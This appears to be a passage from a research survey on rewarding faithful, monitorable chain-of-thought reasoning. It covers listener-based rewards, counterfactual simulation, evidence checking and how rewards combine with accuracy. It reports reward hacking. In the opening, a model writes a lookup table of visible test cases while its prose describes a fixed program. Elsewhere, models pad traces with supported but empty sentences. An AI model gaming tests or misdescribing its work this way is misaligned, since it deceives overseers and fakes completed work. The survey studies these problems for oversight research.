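An answer may depend entirely on the content of a trace, but not in the way a reader would expect. For example, a reward for dependence would not by itself favour plain English over the fixed code that Liu and colleagues trained a model to use.

The code repair experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* contains a more ordinary example. In one trace from a model trained with FACT, the model describes what the program should do, identifies errors in how the program reads its input, and announces a corrected version, but then writes a lookup table of the visible test cases. The final answer is the same table, so the trace does show what the model went on to do. However, a reader has to look at the code to spot the cheating, because the sentences around it describe a fixed program.

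## Rewards from a second model that reads the reasoning

A model's answer can depend on a trace that readers misunderstand. One remedy is to reward the model during training when a reader understands the trace correctly. People would be too slow for this, so researchers use a second language model as the reader. They have asked it to continue the reasoning, predict how the first model would answer a different question, or check each step against evidence. Anwar and colleagues' reward for a monitor's accuracy is a version of the prediction task.

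### Continuing the reasoning

Anil and colleagues proposed an early form of this idea in 2021, the prover-verifier game, in which one model writes solutions and another judges them. Kirchner and colleagues built on it in 2024 to make language models' text more legible. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expands the reader's role with REMUL, a method in which the model in training is the speaker and three listener models have to finish its reasoning.

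REMUL keeps the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a trace's lines and hides the rest, including the answer. Each listener reads the question and one of these openings, then continues to an answer of its own. With three listeners and three openings, there are nine answers, and the reward is the number that match the speaker's:

r_match = sum over listeners i and openings j of 1[a_ij = a]

Here a is the speaker's answer, a_ij is listener i's answer given opening j, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

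Suppose the speaker answers the question about the pens in four lines, restating the question, multiplying, subtracting, and giving the answer. The complete trace would probably earn 9. The failed trace, which ends with 180 − 30 = 160, would earn about 3 at most, because a listener that sees only the first two lines will subtract correctly and get 150. The reward can therefore penalise a mistake without using the right answer. But the sparse trace would also earn 9, because the listeners have the question and can do both calculations themselves, and the formula doesn't subtract the matches they would have reached without a trace.

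Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,250 reasoning puzzles and tested them on four harder benchmarks. The matching reward alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Phi. To prevent this, they tried adding correctness to the same reward:

r = r_match + 3 × correct

In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy and the rate of mentioning hints were both lower after training. The correctness part of the reward stagnated while the matching part rose slowly, and Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict. The weights may have contributed, because matching can add up to 9 in the printed formula and a right answer adds 3, although the paper describes the two properties as equally rewarded.

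The final version of REMUL trains for the two properties separately. After reinforcement learning with the matching reward, a round of supervised fine-tuning adjusts a small set of added parameters to make correct answers more likely. Its loss counts only the tokens of the final answer:

loss = −sum over answer tokens i of log p(y_i | x, y_<i)

where x is the question and y_<i is everything the model has written before token i. Because the trace's own tokens don't count, this stage doesn't directly teach the model to reason differently. The results for Qwen, averaged over the four benchmarks, were:

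| Training | Accuracy (%) | Mentions the hint (%) | Early answering | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Matching only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Matching and correctness in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Mentioning hints only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |

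The last two columns show the results of Lanham and colleagues' truncation and mistake-insertion tests on the speaker's own trace. Both scores are high if the speaker does badly when its trace is truncated or has a mistake inserted, which suggests that it relies on its reasoning.

REMUL improved on the untrained model in every column but lost part of the gain that matching alone had produced. The fine-tuning stage may be responsible. When a trace argues for a wrong answer, a loss that covers only the answer teaches the model to write the right answer instead of following its reasoning.

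The rise in mentions of hints is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rate covers only questions on which the hint changed the answer. On one benchmark, it rose from 56.7% (34 of 60 traces) before training to 59.3% (35 of 59) after. On another, it rose from 63 of 100 to 64 of 99. A trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained a listed phrase such as "You think" or "I agree", so a passing remark was enough. The model also became slightly more deferential, changing its answer to match the hint on 41.8% of questions, up from 38.6%.

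The other two measures don't have this problem, but both depend on how often the speaker answers correctly after the intervention. A model that became less accurate could therefore score higher, unless the researchers adjusted for its overall accuracy. This might explain some of the gain from the matching reward alone, but not REMUL's gain, because REMUL's accuracy went up.

A speaker could try to earn the matching reward by stating its answer in the first line, where every listener could copy it. Doing this often should have lowered Qwen's early-answering score, but the score rose on three of the four benchmarks. The traces did become 1% to 8% shorter on three benchmarks, though they became 3% longer on the other. Expressions such as "Wait" and "Hold on" became less frequent on all four. Sivakumaran and colleagues see this as more direct reasoning, but a listener that reads only the opening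 of a trace would also be misled by a mistake that the speaker later corrects. The reward may therefore discourage the speaker from honestly reporting its corrections.

The choice of listeners also mattered. With three copies of Qwen as listeners, accuracy rose about as much as before, but mentions of hints increased by less than 1 point on the two benchmarks tested, compared with nearly 3 points for the mixed group. Using a single listener chosen at random removed the accuracy gains as well. A copy of the speaker probably fills gaps in the trace the same way the speaker would, so it is a poor test of whether other models could follow the reasoning.

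### Predicting the answer to a different question

If a trace shows why a model chose its answer, a reader should be able to predict how the model would answer if the question changed. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models for this property with a method they call CST.

In the main version, the model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and then the same question without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the trace and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the plain question. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction matches that answer. Every question has two options, so knowing that the cue changed the answer is enough to identify the answer to the plain question.

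Suppose the professor favours 160 and the model answers 160, with 150 as the other option:

| Effect of the professor's opinion | What the trace contains | Simulator's prediction without the opinion | Model's answer without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It changed the answer | "I'll go with the professor" | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| It changed the answer | An argument for 160 | 160 | 150 | 0 |
| None | "I'll go with the professor" | 150 | 160 | 0 |
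| None | An argument for 160 | 160 | 160 | 1 |

The score penalises a model for reporting that the cue influenced its answer when it didn't, and for failing to report it when it did. It doesn't penalise following the professor, so a model that always defers to him can get the maximum score by reporting it. The score also needs no human labels, because running the model without the cue shows whether the cue affected the answer.

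When a trace scores 0, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence explicitly. It has ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction. Training then makes the rewritten trace more likely and the original less likely:

loss = −R × log p(rewritten) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(original))

Here p is the probability that the model writes that trace and its answer. The weight R depends on a control in which the simulator makes the same prediction from the answer alone. The trace is helping if the simulator predicts better with it than without it, and misleading if the simulator predicts worse.

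Hase and Potts trained GPT-OSS-120B with this method on logic, ethics and law questions. They measured monitorability with the G-mean, the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers the simulator catches and the share of other answers it correctly clears. The G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on the four datasets. On the logic questions, the simulator caught 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Predictions from the answer alone hardly changed, so the improvement came from the content of the traces.

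In Hase and Potts's worked example, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable for her to eat the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model answers yes if her opinion is left out and no if it is included. Before training, the model reasoned in the trace for the second case that taking the donut was rude but minor. Hase and Potts describe this trace as silent about her opinion, though the printed version mentions it in passing without giving it as a reason. After training, the model still answers no, but in the trace it first explains why the act was inconsiderate and why it would say yes, then states that it will adjust its response to her view.

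Telling a model about the test helped, but much less than training on it. With the best prompt, Qwen3-235B's G-mean was still 25 points below the trained model's. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning with the same simulator. It brought GPT-OSS-120B to a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than ten. On cues that the model hadn't seen in training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting shortened it slightly, to 133.

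These gains may come largely from how easy the task is. One sentence naming the cue is enough for a correct prediction, whatever the rest of the trace contains. Hase and Potts also tried a version in which a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. The trace then has to show how the model reasons about the subject, because the model writes it without seeing the related question. To stop the simulator from succeeding by solving the new question itself, they kept only questions that the simulator and the model answered differently.

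On these questions the improvement was about 2 points. Before training, reading the trace added only 1.5 points to the simulator's accuracy on two of the datasets, and training raised this to 2.4 and 3 points. On two others, the model's answers became more predictive but its traces did not. There was no improvement on MMLU. So the model learned to report a particular kind of influence very well but learned little about making its reasoning informative in general. Training on one version of the task also didn't improve results on the other.

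Training helped less with cues that argue against an option, such as a fake comment in the program code marking an answer as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training on such cues raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option. Hase and Potts suspect that models handle negation poorly.

The training reward had no term for correct answers, and training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points. The researchers expect that adding one would eliminate this drop, but REMUL's combined reward shows that this isn't guaranteed.

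### Checking each step against evidence

A second model can also judge the reasoning steps directly. This is easiest when the model being trained answers from documents, because each step can cite a passage. Two 2026 papers do this with different methods, both named FaithRL.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, use questions that require several documents, such as one that gives a person's birthplace and another that names the river running through it. The training data lists the documents each question needs. A verifier marks a step as faithful if the information it uses comes only from those documents. GRPO then calculates an advantage A for the whole answer as usual, and each step gets A × M, where

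| | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| A is positive | M = 1 | M = α |
| A is zero or negative | M = α | M = 1 |

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary GRPO. The best results came with α = 0, where training reinforces only the supported steps in good answers and penalises only the unsupported steps in bad ones.

Applied to the four traces about the pens, this would correct the way ordinary GRPO treats true and false steps. If the verifier could check arithmetic, the steps would get these advantages:

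| Step | Trace | Ordinary GRPO | Step-level credit, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 12 = 180 | Complete | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 15 × 12 = 170 | False | +0.58 | 0 |
| 15 × 12 = 180 | Failed | −1.73 | 0 |
| 180 − 30 = 160 | Failed | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With step-level credit, only the true multiplication gains, and the penalty falls on the subtraction that went wrong.

Gui and colleagues combine this with a reward that lets the model decline to answer. Before training, the model gets a share x₀ of questions right and a share y₀ wrong. The reward is then y₀ for a right answer, −x₀ for a wrong one, and 0 for declining an answerable question. For a model that starts with 60% right and 15% wrong, answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. Some questions lack a document needed to answer them, and declining those counts as a right answer.

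For Qwen2.5-7B, the average results on three benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| GRPO with the new reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with step-level credit | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| FaithRL (both) | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Step-level credit alone lowered accuracy by 5 points compared with GRPO, and most of the fall in wrong answers came from making it safer for the model to decline to answer. The two parts worked much better together. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full method also beat GRPO on accuracy, 84.3% to 80.7%, but needed 13.7% more GPU time.

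The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during FaithRL training but stayed roughly the same under GRPO. FaithRL rewards such steps, so a rise was likely. Gui and colleagues also compared the two models on GSM8K, which neither had trained on. In correct answers, 68.3% of the FaithRL model's steps agreed with the reference solution, compared with 52.3% for GRPO. A valid alternative method would count as unfaithful in this comparison, but this affects both models.

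Their verifier can still pass bad reasoning. It checks whether a step uses the necessary evidence, but a step can use the right document and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The method also needs training data that lists the evidence for every question.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) train small reasoning models without needing such lists. A classifier scores each sentence of the trace +1 if the supplied passage supports it and −1 if it doesn't. These scores apply only when the final answer is right. When it is wrong, the whole trace gets −1, which penalizes even the correct steps.

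Nie and colleagues partly make up for this by resampling. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, they cut the trace just before it and have the model continue from there. Comparing the two versions isolates the step where they diverge, because they share an opening. Let R be the reward of the original and R′ that of the new version. The shared opening gets (R + R′)/2 on average, the old ending differs from that by −(R′ − R)/2, and the new ending by +(R′ − R)/2. If the original earns −1 and the new version earns +1, the opening averages 0 and training pushes the two endings in opposite directions.

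During training, the models learned to exploit the sentence scores by writing sentences that the passage supported but that added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore added a penalty for repeating the same meaning. It compares each sentence with all earlier ones, and if the closest match has a similarity above 0.9, the sentence loses 0.2 for each time the trace has returned to that match. A supported sentence's score never falls below 0. The penalty catches a model that keeps restating one fact, but a model could avoid it by reciting a new fact from the passage each time, relevant or not. Gui and colleagues' verifier is stricter about relevance, because the required evidence doesn't include irrelevant documents.

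A 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 62.3 for accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 44.9 before training and 38.7 for GRPO. Removing the resampling lowered the average to 54.3, while removing the penalty for repeated meaning lowered it only to 61.1. For correct answers on one news-story benchmark, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. GRPO improved support for the final answers but reduced it for the reasoning.

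In a human check of 200 responses from this model, the classifier had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%, so a fair number of sentences received the wrong sign. A different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the traces in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, also have the model answer from documents, but require it to lay out its work in a fixed form. It writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons with citations, and then answers. Their method, CRAFT, adds up four rewards: one each for the right format, the right documents and the right answer, and one from a judge model that asks four questions:

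1. Does the reasoning follow the plan?
2. Does it cite only the documents on the list?
3. Does the answer follow from the reasoning?
4. Do the cited documents support the claims?

The reward from the judge is the share of these questions it answers with yes. For the final evaluation, the same judge gives each trace a single pass or fail. The table shows a 7B model's accuracy (exact matches with the reference answer) and the share of its traces that passed, both as percentages.

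| Training | MuSiQue accuracy | MuSiQue passes | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA passes | 2WikiMultiHopQA accuracy | 2WikiMultiHopQA passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 76.9 |
| CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5 | 82.0 | 62.5 | 94.8 | 76.5 | 94.7 |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1 | 83.9 | 64.1 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 96.8 |

The judge's reward improved both measures in every case, but by only about 2 points. Rewards that a program can compute produced most of the gain, including most of the rise in the judge's pass rate. Having to name the right documents before reasoning may explain much of that gain. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned the format but still got almost every answer wrong.

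Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the same judge for training and evaluation is circular. They asked two annotators to assess 500 traces from the trained model on MuSiQue, and the judge agreed with them 93% of the time on average. The judge was less reliable on flawed traces. It passed 33 of the 113 traces in which the annotators found faulty citations, and 25 of the 108 in which they found that the documents didn't support the claims. A model that learned to make the kinds of error this judge misses would still receive the full reward.

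### Support by evidence and the model's own computation

In all three methods, "faithful" describes how the trace relates to the documents, whereas elsewhere it describes how the trace relates to the computation behind the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues are explicit about this and do not claim that CRAFT's traces recover the model's latent computation. Gui and colleagues consider a trace faithful if the knowledge it uses is exactly the evidence the question requires.

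As with correctness, reasoning can be supported by evidence but unfaithful, or faithful but unsupported. A model might answer the question about the river from memory, then write two steps that cite the right documents. Another might misread the passage, write down the misreading, and base its answer on it. A document checker would mark that step as unsupported even though it accurately reports the model's reasoning. Penalising the step is useful if the model then reads more carefully, but the model could also keep relying on the misreading and stop writing it down.

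Nie and colleagues collected traces with a right answer and at least one unsupported sentence, then had GPT-5.2 write new questions designed to exploit the mistake in that sentence. The model that wrote the traces gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of the new questions, which suggests that the written mistakes often reflected real misunderstandings rather than careless wording.

However, the failure rate is probably too high, because the researchers told GPT-5.2 to make the questions as misleading as possible and kept the one from each set of five that caused the most errors. Equally misleading questions built on supported sentences might also have caused many failures, so a fair comparison would use them.

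A more informative comparison on these questions is between trained models, where the failure rate was 47.1% after GRPO and 34.5% after FaithRL. If FaithRL had only taught the model to leave its misreadings out of the text, the model should have failed about as often as before. FaithRL's advantage over GRPO was also larger here than on ordinary questions from the same benchmark. So training on evidence seems to have changed how the model read the passages, not just how it wrote about them.

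Nie and colleagues also looked for the sentences on which an answer depended. They removed sentences one at a time to find the one whose removal made the answer least likely, then repeated this for that sentence, and so on back to the passage. For correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences along this path fell from 19.3% to 5.0% after training. So training improved the parts of the trace that influenced the answer, at least by this measure. But the method always finds a path, even if every sentence on it has little influence, so the result doesn't show that the answer depended strongly on the trace.

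### Whether reasoning that others can follow is reasoning the model used

Rewards from a second reader do not require a model to have followed the trace it writes, though methods that use them often assume that a trace others can follow is one the model itself followed. A model could reach the answer of 150 pens immediately, write the complete trace afterwards, and still satisfy all the readers. Listeners would reach 150, a simulator could work out what happens with 16 boxes, and a checker would approve both calculations. A model that reasoned in a private code would fail with all of them, even if its answer depended closely on that code.

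Still, the two properties could go together in practice. REMUL provides the best test because its listeners never check whether the speaker uses its own trace. Rewarding the speaker only for matching its listeners' answers made its own answers more sensitive to mistakes added to the trace on all four benchmarks. Yu and colleagues' bonus for sufficiency also raised causal importance. This is probably because a trace with the necessary steps in order helps its writer as well as other readers, so the writer comes to rely on it.

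The effect was small, with an average rise from 0.697 to 0.739, and other ways of making a trace more informative didn't produce it. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded Qwen directly for mentioning hints, the rate of mentions rose by more than 12 points, but both measures of reliance on the trace fell. A reader of those traces would learn more about the hint and less about how the rest of the reasoning led to the answer. The same could be true after CST, which also teaches a model to name what influenced it. A correct prediction shows that the trace contained information about the model's behaviour, but the model may have added that information to help the simulator after settling on its answer.

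The reward also depends on how much the reader can work out for itself. A strong reader can fill in a missing step or correct a false one, so it rewards the sparse and false traces about the pens almost as much as the complete one. A weaker reader needs the steps written out. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe a method by West and colleagues (2025) that goes further by having a weak model write some of the tokens during training, so the stronger model has to reason in a way the weak one can follow. But a weak reader is also easier to mislead, and its reward is weak evidence about steps it can't check.

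## Combining the terms with accuracy, and what they cost

A developer who wants both accurate answers and faithful reasoning has to put them into one training objective. The simplest way is to add a weighted score for the reasoning to the outcome reward. They can also reward a right answer only if its reasoning passes a check, or maximise accuracy while keeping the reasoning score above a minimum. This choice affects which traces training reinforces, even if the reasoning score stays the same.

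### When the weight stops mattering

In a weighted sum, the weight λ is supposed to set how much the extra term counts. GRPO cancels λ whenever all the answers to a question are right, as happened with the bonus for the complete trace about the pens. Suppose four answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the quality of their reasoning. The table shows their advantages if all four are right, and if only the first two are right.

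| Score | All right, λ = 0.1 | All right, λ = 1 | First two right, λ = 0.1 | First two right, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | +1.02 | +1.26 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −1.02 | −1.26 |
| 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.34 | −0.98 | −0.63 |

If all four answers are right, both weights give the same advantages. If two are wrong, the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.1 has little effect.

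The strength of the term therefore depends on how often the outcomes tie, which changes during training. A model that gets a question right half the time produces a tie in 12.5% of groups of four answers. At 90% accuracy, the figure is 66%. A term with a small weight can thus have little effect early in training and a large one later. Larger groups tie less often: at 90% accuracy, about 19% of groups of 16 do.

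Ranking right answers by the quality of their reasoning is harmless if the score is good. But scores of 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 would give the same advantages as the scores in the table, so a meaningless difference between traces can count as much as a real one.

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Arora and Zanette did for length penalties. The advantages for four right answers then range from −0.03 to +0.03 with a weight of 0.1, and from −0.3 to +0.3 with a weight of 1. Another remedy is to standardise the outcomes and the scores separately before adding them, which would give advantages from −0.13 to +0.13 with a weight of 0.1.

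### Four terms in one reward

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with a weighted sum. The model has to restate the problem, list the facts, write a plan, reason, answer, and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is

R = 0.25 × (r_corr + r_struct + r_ref + r_conf)

The first term, r_corr, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is 1 if every section appears exactly once and in order. The third gives 1/3 of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the main reasoning. The last is 1 − (p − r_corr)², where p is the stated confidence divided by 10, with a penalty if no confidence is stated. Full confidence therefore earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

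Sun and colleagues sampled only four answers per question. Suppose all four are right, correctly laid out and fully confident, but one never uses the word "plan". Its reward is 0.917 and the others get 1, so its advantage is −1.73, the same as for the wrong answer about the pens. Groups with four right answers were probably less common than they could have been, because Qwen3-8B had previously got 1,400 of the 2,000 training questions wrong.

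The models first learned the layout from about 8,000 correct solutions. Reinforcement learning then made them refer to their earlier sections far more often. On the 2024 AIME, the share of the 8B model's traces that cited the plan rose from 36% to 92%. Claude Opus judged at least 91.8% of such references relevant to the step they appeared in. But the reward mostly taught the models to mention a plan they were already following. According to another judge, the reasoning followed the plan in 89% to 98% of traces before reinforcement learning, depending on the model and benchmark, and in 90% to 97% afterwards.

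The comparison models, trained on ordinary traces and rewarded only for correctness, mentioned hints less often. When a professor's hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, the 8B ReFIne model mentioned it 96% of the time on AIME, compared with 66% for the 8B comparison model. On GPQA the gap was smaller, at 86% to 82%. Sun and colleagues partly credit the list of facts for the higher rates. However, a model that lists everything in the question will mention the hint whether or not it affected the answer, and across all problems the ReFIne models did mention hints 1.28 times as often as the comparison models.

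In a stronger test, the researchers took questions the models had answered correctly, multiplied every number in the early sections by a random factor between 2 and 5, and had the models reason again. Accuracy on AIME fell by 37.5 points for the 1.7B model and 18.8 points for the 8B model. The larger models often corrected the numbers that no longer matched the question. The early sections therefore influenced the answers, though the comparison models have no such sections to test.

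On the four main benchmarks, accuracy was broadly similar to that of the comparison models. On harder competitions, it was lower in every case:

| Benchmark | 1.7B, correctness only | 1.7B, ReFIne | 4B, correctness only | 4B, ReFIne | 8B, correctness only | 8B, ReFIne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 29.0% | 57.0% | 47.7% | 68.3% | 56.7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.0% | 15.7% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 40.0% | 34.3% |
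| HMMT 2025 | 18.3% | 15.7% | 34.3% | 28.0% | 41.7% | 38.0% |

Sun and colleagues regard the lower accuracy as an expected trade-off of training for other properties. The extra rewards may not be the cause, though, because the two sets of models also learned from differently written solutions. When the researchers removed the reward for references from the smallest model's training, its accuracy on the main benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 points. This drop is also uncertain because three repeats of the full recipe scored 74.5%, 79.8% and 83.0% on GSM8K.

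The confidence reward has a similar problem. Sun and colleagues write that removing it made stated confidence match accuracy less closely, but in their results the match improved on three of the four benchmarks.

Some other experiments found a smaller loss of accuracy. Accuracy with Yu and colleagues' bonuses was about the same as with outcome training, and REMUL scored one point lower than training for correctness alone.

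### Rewarding only answers that agree with their reasoning

A gate multiplies the terms instead of adding them:

r = correct × consistent

Here "consistent" is 1 if the reasoning passes a check and 0 if it fails. A wrong answer gets no reward, however good its reasoning looks. If all four answers are right and pass the check, every advantage is zero, so small differences between them have no effect. Mendi and Bent's reward is a milder version in which a right answer gets 1 even without the bonus.

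With a gate, fewer answers earn a reward. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and half of those solutions pass the check. A group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one right answer, but only a 56% chance of containing one that also passes. On hard problems, a gate may leave the model with too little to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues at Apple tested a gate in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, to count objects, judge their positions and solve some geometry problems. They call a response faithful if its answer matches the conclusion of its reasoning, but they note that this doesn't establish whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process.

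The researchers first trained the models with a reward for correctness and a small bonus for format. Accuracy rose, but the answers became less consistent with the reasoning. The models were also easy to mislead with a false caption or a false opening to their reasoning. To make them more robust, the researchers added captions or reasoning openings to 40% of the counting and position questions. Half of these additions were true, because a model trained only on false captions could learn to reject them all without using the picture.

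This training helped a good deal with false captions and less with false openings. Some models learned to describe the scene from scratch before answering. But the models' answers still became less consistent with their reasoning, even as the models became more robust to misleading text.

Zhao and colleagues then added the gate, which gave credit for a right answer only if a Qwen3 model judged that it agreed with its reasoning. Without the added text, answers and reasoning stayed aligned, and the share of responses to ordinary questions that were both right and consistent generally rose. However, the models now relied too heavily on misleading text, and training took considerably more computation because it called a second model for every response.

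Combining the gate with the added text made training unstable, and the model's output often collapsed. In one example, a picture of carrot sticks was falsely captioned as celery sticks. The model trained without the gate examined the picture and answered correctly, while the gated model copied the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". In another example, the question was whether a person in a yellow hat stood to the right of someone else. After a false opening, the gated model skipped the reasoning and answered "right" instead of yes or no.

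Zhao and colleagues think the gate made copying too rewarding. Suppose a model that studies the picture is right 70% of the time, and its reasoning agrees with its answer in 65% of those cases. A model that copies the caption is right half the time, and its reasoning always agrees with its answer. Without the gate, the average reward is 0.7 for studying the picture and 0.5 for copying. With the gate, the reward for studying falls to 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, while the reward for copying stays at 0.5. The percentages for studying the picture are invented, but they show how a consistency check can favour a less accurate way of answering.

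A gate should therefore work better once the model can already reason consistently about the task, or if the check also tests whether the reasoning uses the picture. Zhao and colleagues describe their combined runs as early attempts. They also found that results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than when the training data changed.

### Setting a minimum

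A weighted sum fixes the price of faithfulness in advance, whereas a constraint fixes the amount. The objective becomes

maximise accuracy, subject to V(θ) ≥ V_min

where θ stands for the model's parameters and V is some measure of faithfulness. While V is comfortably above the minimum, training can pursue accuracy alone. If an update would push V below the minimum, training changes the update, for example by projection. Let g be the update that best improves accuracy and v the direction in which V rises fastest. If the two conflict (g · v < 0), the corrected update is

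g′ = g − (g · v / v · v) × v

With g = (3, −1) and v = (0, 1), this gives (3, 0), which keeps the part of the update that doesn't affect V and drops the part that would lower it.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, propose a method of this kind that deletes a random step from the trace and rewards the model if its answer changes. For V, they use the average KL divergence between the answer probabilities with and without the deleted step. They call V a Lyapunov function, after the quantities engineers use to prove that a system stays stable.

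They tried the method on a 1.5B model with 200 school mathematics problems. Over 50 training steps, V never reached the minimum, so the method never had to correct an update. They conclude that the reward alone preserved the model's reasoning. But they had set the minimum at −0.05. A KL divergence can't be negative, so no update could have violated the constraint, and the run did not test it.

V also stayed at about 0.0000035, which means that deleting a step hardly changed the answer probabilities, even though the reward was meant to make answers depend on individual steps. A minimum of 0.1 would have been a real test, because the model would have had to depend far more on its steps to meet it.

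The method's average reward was −0.13, compared with −0.34 for GRPO, but training took 5.2 hours instead of 1.5. Basu and Chakraborty did not measure how much the model used its steps after training, and they acknowledge that this needs to be measured, including on larger models. A constraint can make a difference if the model can satisfy it. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, the limit on drift greatly reduced false alarms, although it did not set a minimum for faithfulness.

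Most of Basu and Chakraborty's paper measures existing models. They define necessity as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the share that recover the answer alone. (This is a different property from the sufficiency of a whole trace.) Their score is

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

They found that OpenAI's o4-mini and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher than most of the 16 models tested, and concluded that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models use their steps. That conclusion would be hard to reconcile with the decline that Han and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

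However, the evidence for o4-mini is doubtful. In one task, the model labeled reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers gave it the review and a single step, it recovered its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between two labels would succeed about half the time, so many of its replies probably contained no label that the researchers' program could read. These missing labels would also inflate necessity, because a missing answer differs from the original one.

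### Terms that pull against each other

A developer who wants several properties at once has to check that their terms don't work against each other. StaRPO's path efficiency, which favours traces that go straight from the first step to the last, is likely to conflict with a reward for informative reasoning. Removing a middle step never makes the path longer, so it either raises path efficiency or leaves it unchanged.

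Suppose a trace has steps at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Its path is 2.83 units long and ends 2 units from where it began, so its path efficiency is 0.71. Removing the middle step raises path efficiency to 1, but if a reader needs that step to reach the answer, it also lowers sufficiency from 1 to 0. With equal weights, the full trace scores 1.71 and the shortened one scores 1, so training favours keeping the step. It would favour omitting the step only if path efficiency had more than about 3.4 times the weight of sufficiency.

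If the reader can supply the missing step, though, both traces score 1 for sufficiency, and any positive weight on path efficiency makes training favour the shorter one. The two terms are compatible only while the reader is weak enough to need the steps that a person would want to see. It would be safer to apply path efficiency only to traces that have already passed a completeness check.

Adding up the terms also hides the conflict, because the total can rise when one score improves a lot while another falls. Developers therefore need to track each score separately, which is how REMUL's designers noticed the conflict in their scores.

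### Steady answers that still depend on the reasoning

Training for stability is compatible with training for faithfulness because the two methods change different things. Consistency training adds something irrelevant to the question and rewards the model for keeping its answer, while CSR alters the reasoning and rewards the model for changing its answer. The table shows how three models might answer the question about the pens.

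| Model | Professor suggests 160 | Trace changed from 180 to 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores both changes | 150 | 150 |
| Follows both changes | 160 | 140 |
| Uses its reasoning but ignores the professor | 150 | 140 |

The last model has both properties, because the professor affects neither its trace nor its answer, and its answer still depends on the numbers it writes. A developer needs both tests, since rewarding only steadiness would also favour the model whose answer doesn't depend on its trace, and rewarding only sensitivity would also favour the one that follows the professor. Akter and colleagues' results suggest that a model can improve on both at once, since CSR made their model more sensitive to broken logic but steadier when a trace was only reworded.

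Resisting misleading text can conflict with staying consistent when that text is inside the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues began some traces with a false statement about the picture. Among the open models they tested, those that best resisted such statements also contradicted their own reasoning most often, giving the right answer after a trace that argued for the wrong one. Closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were harder to mislead and also more consistent, so the conflict is not inevitable.

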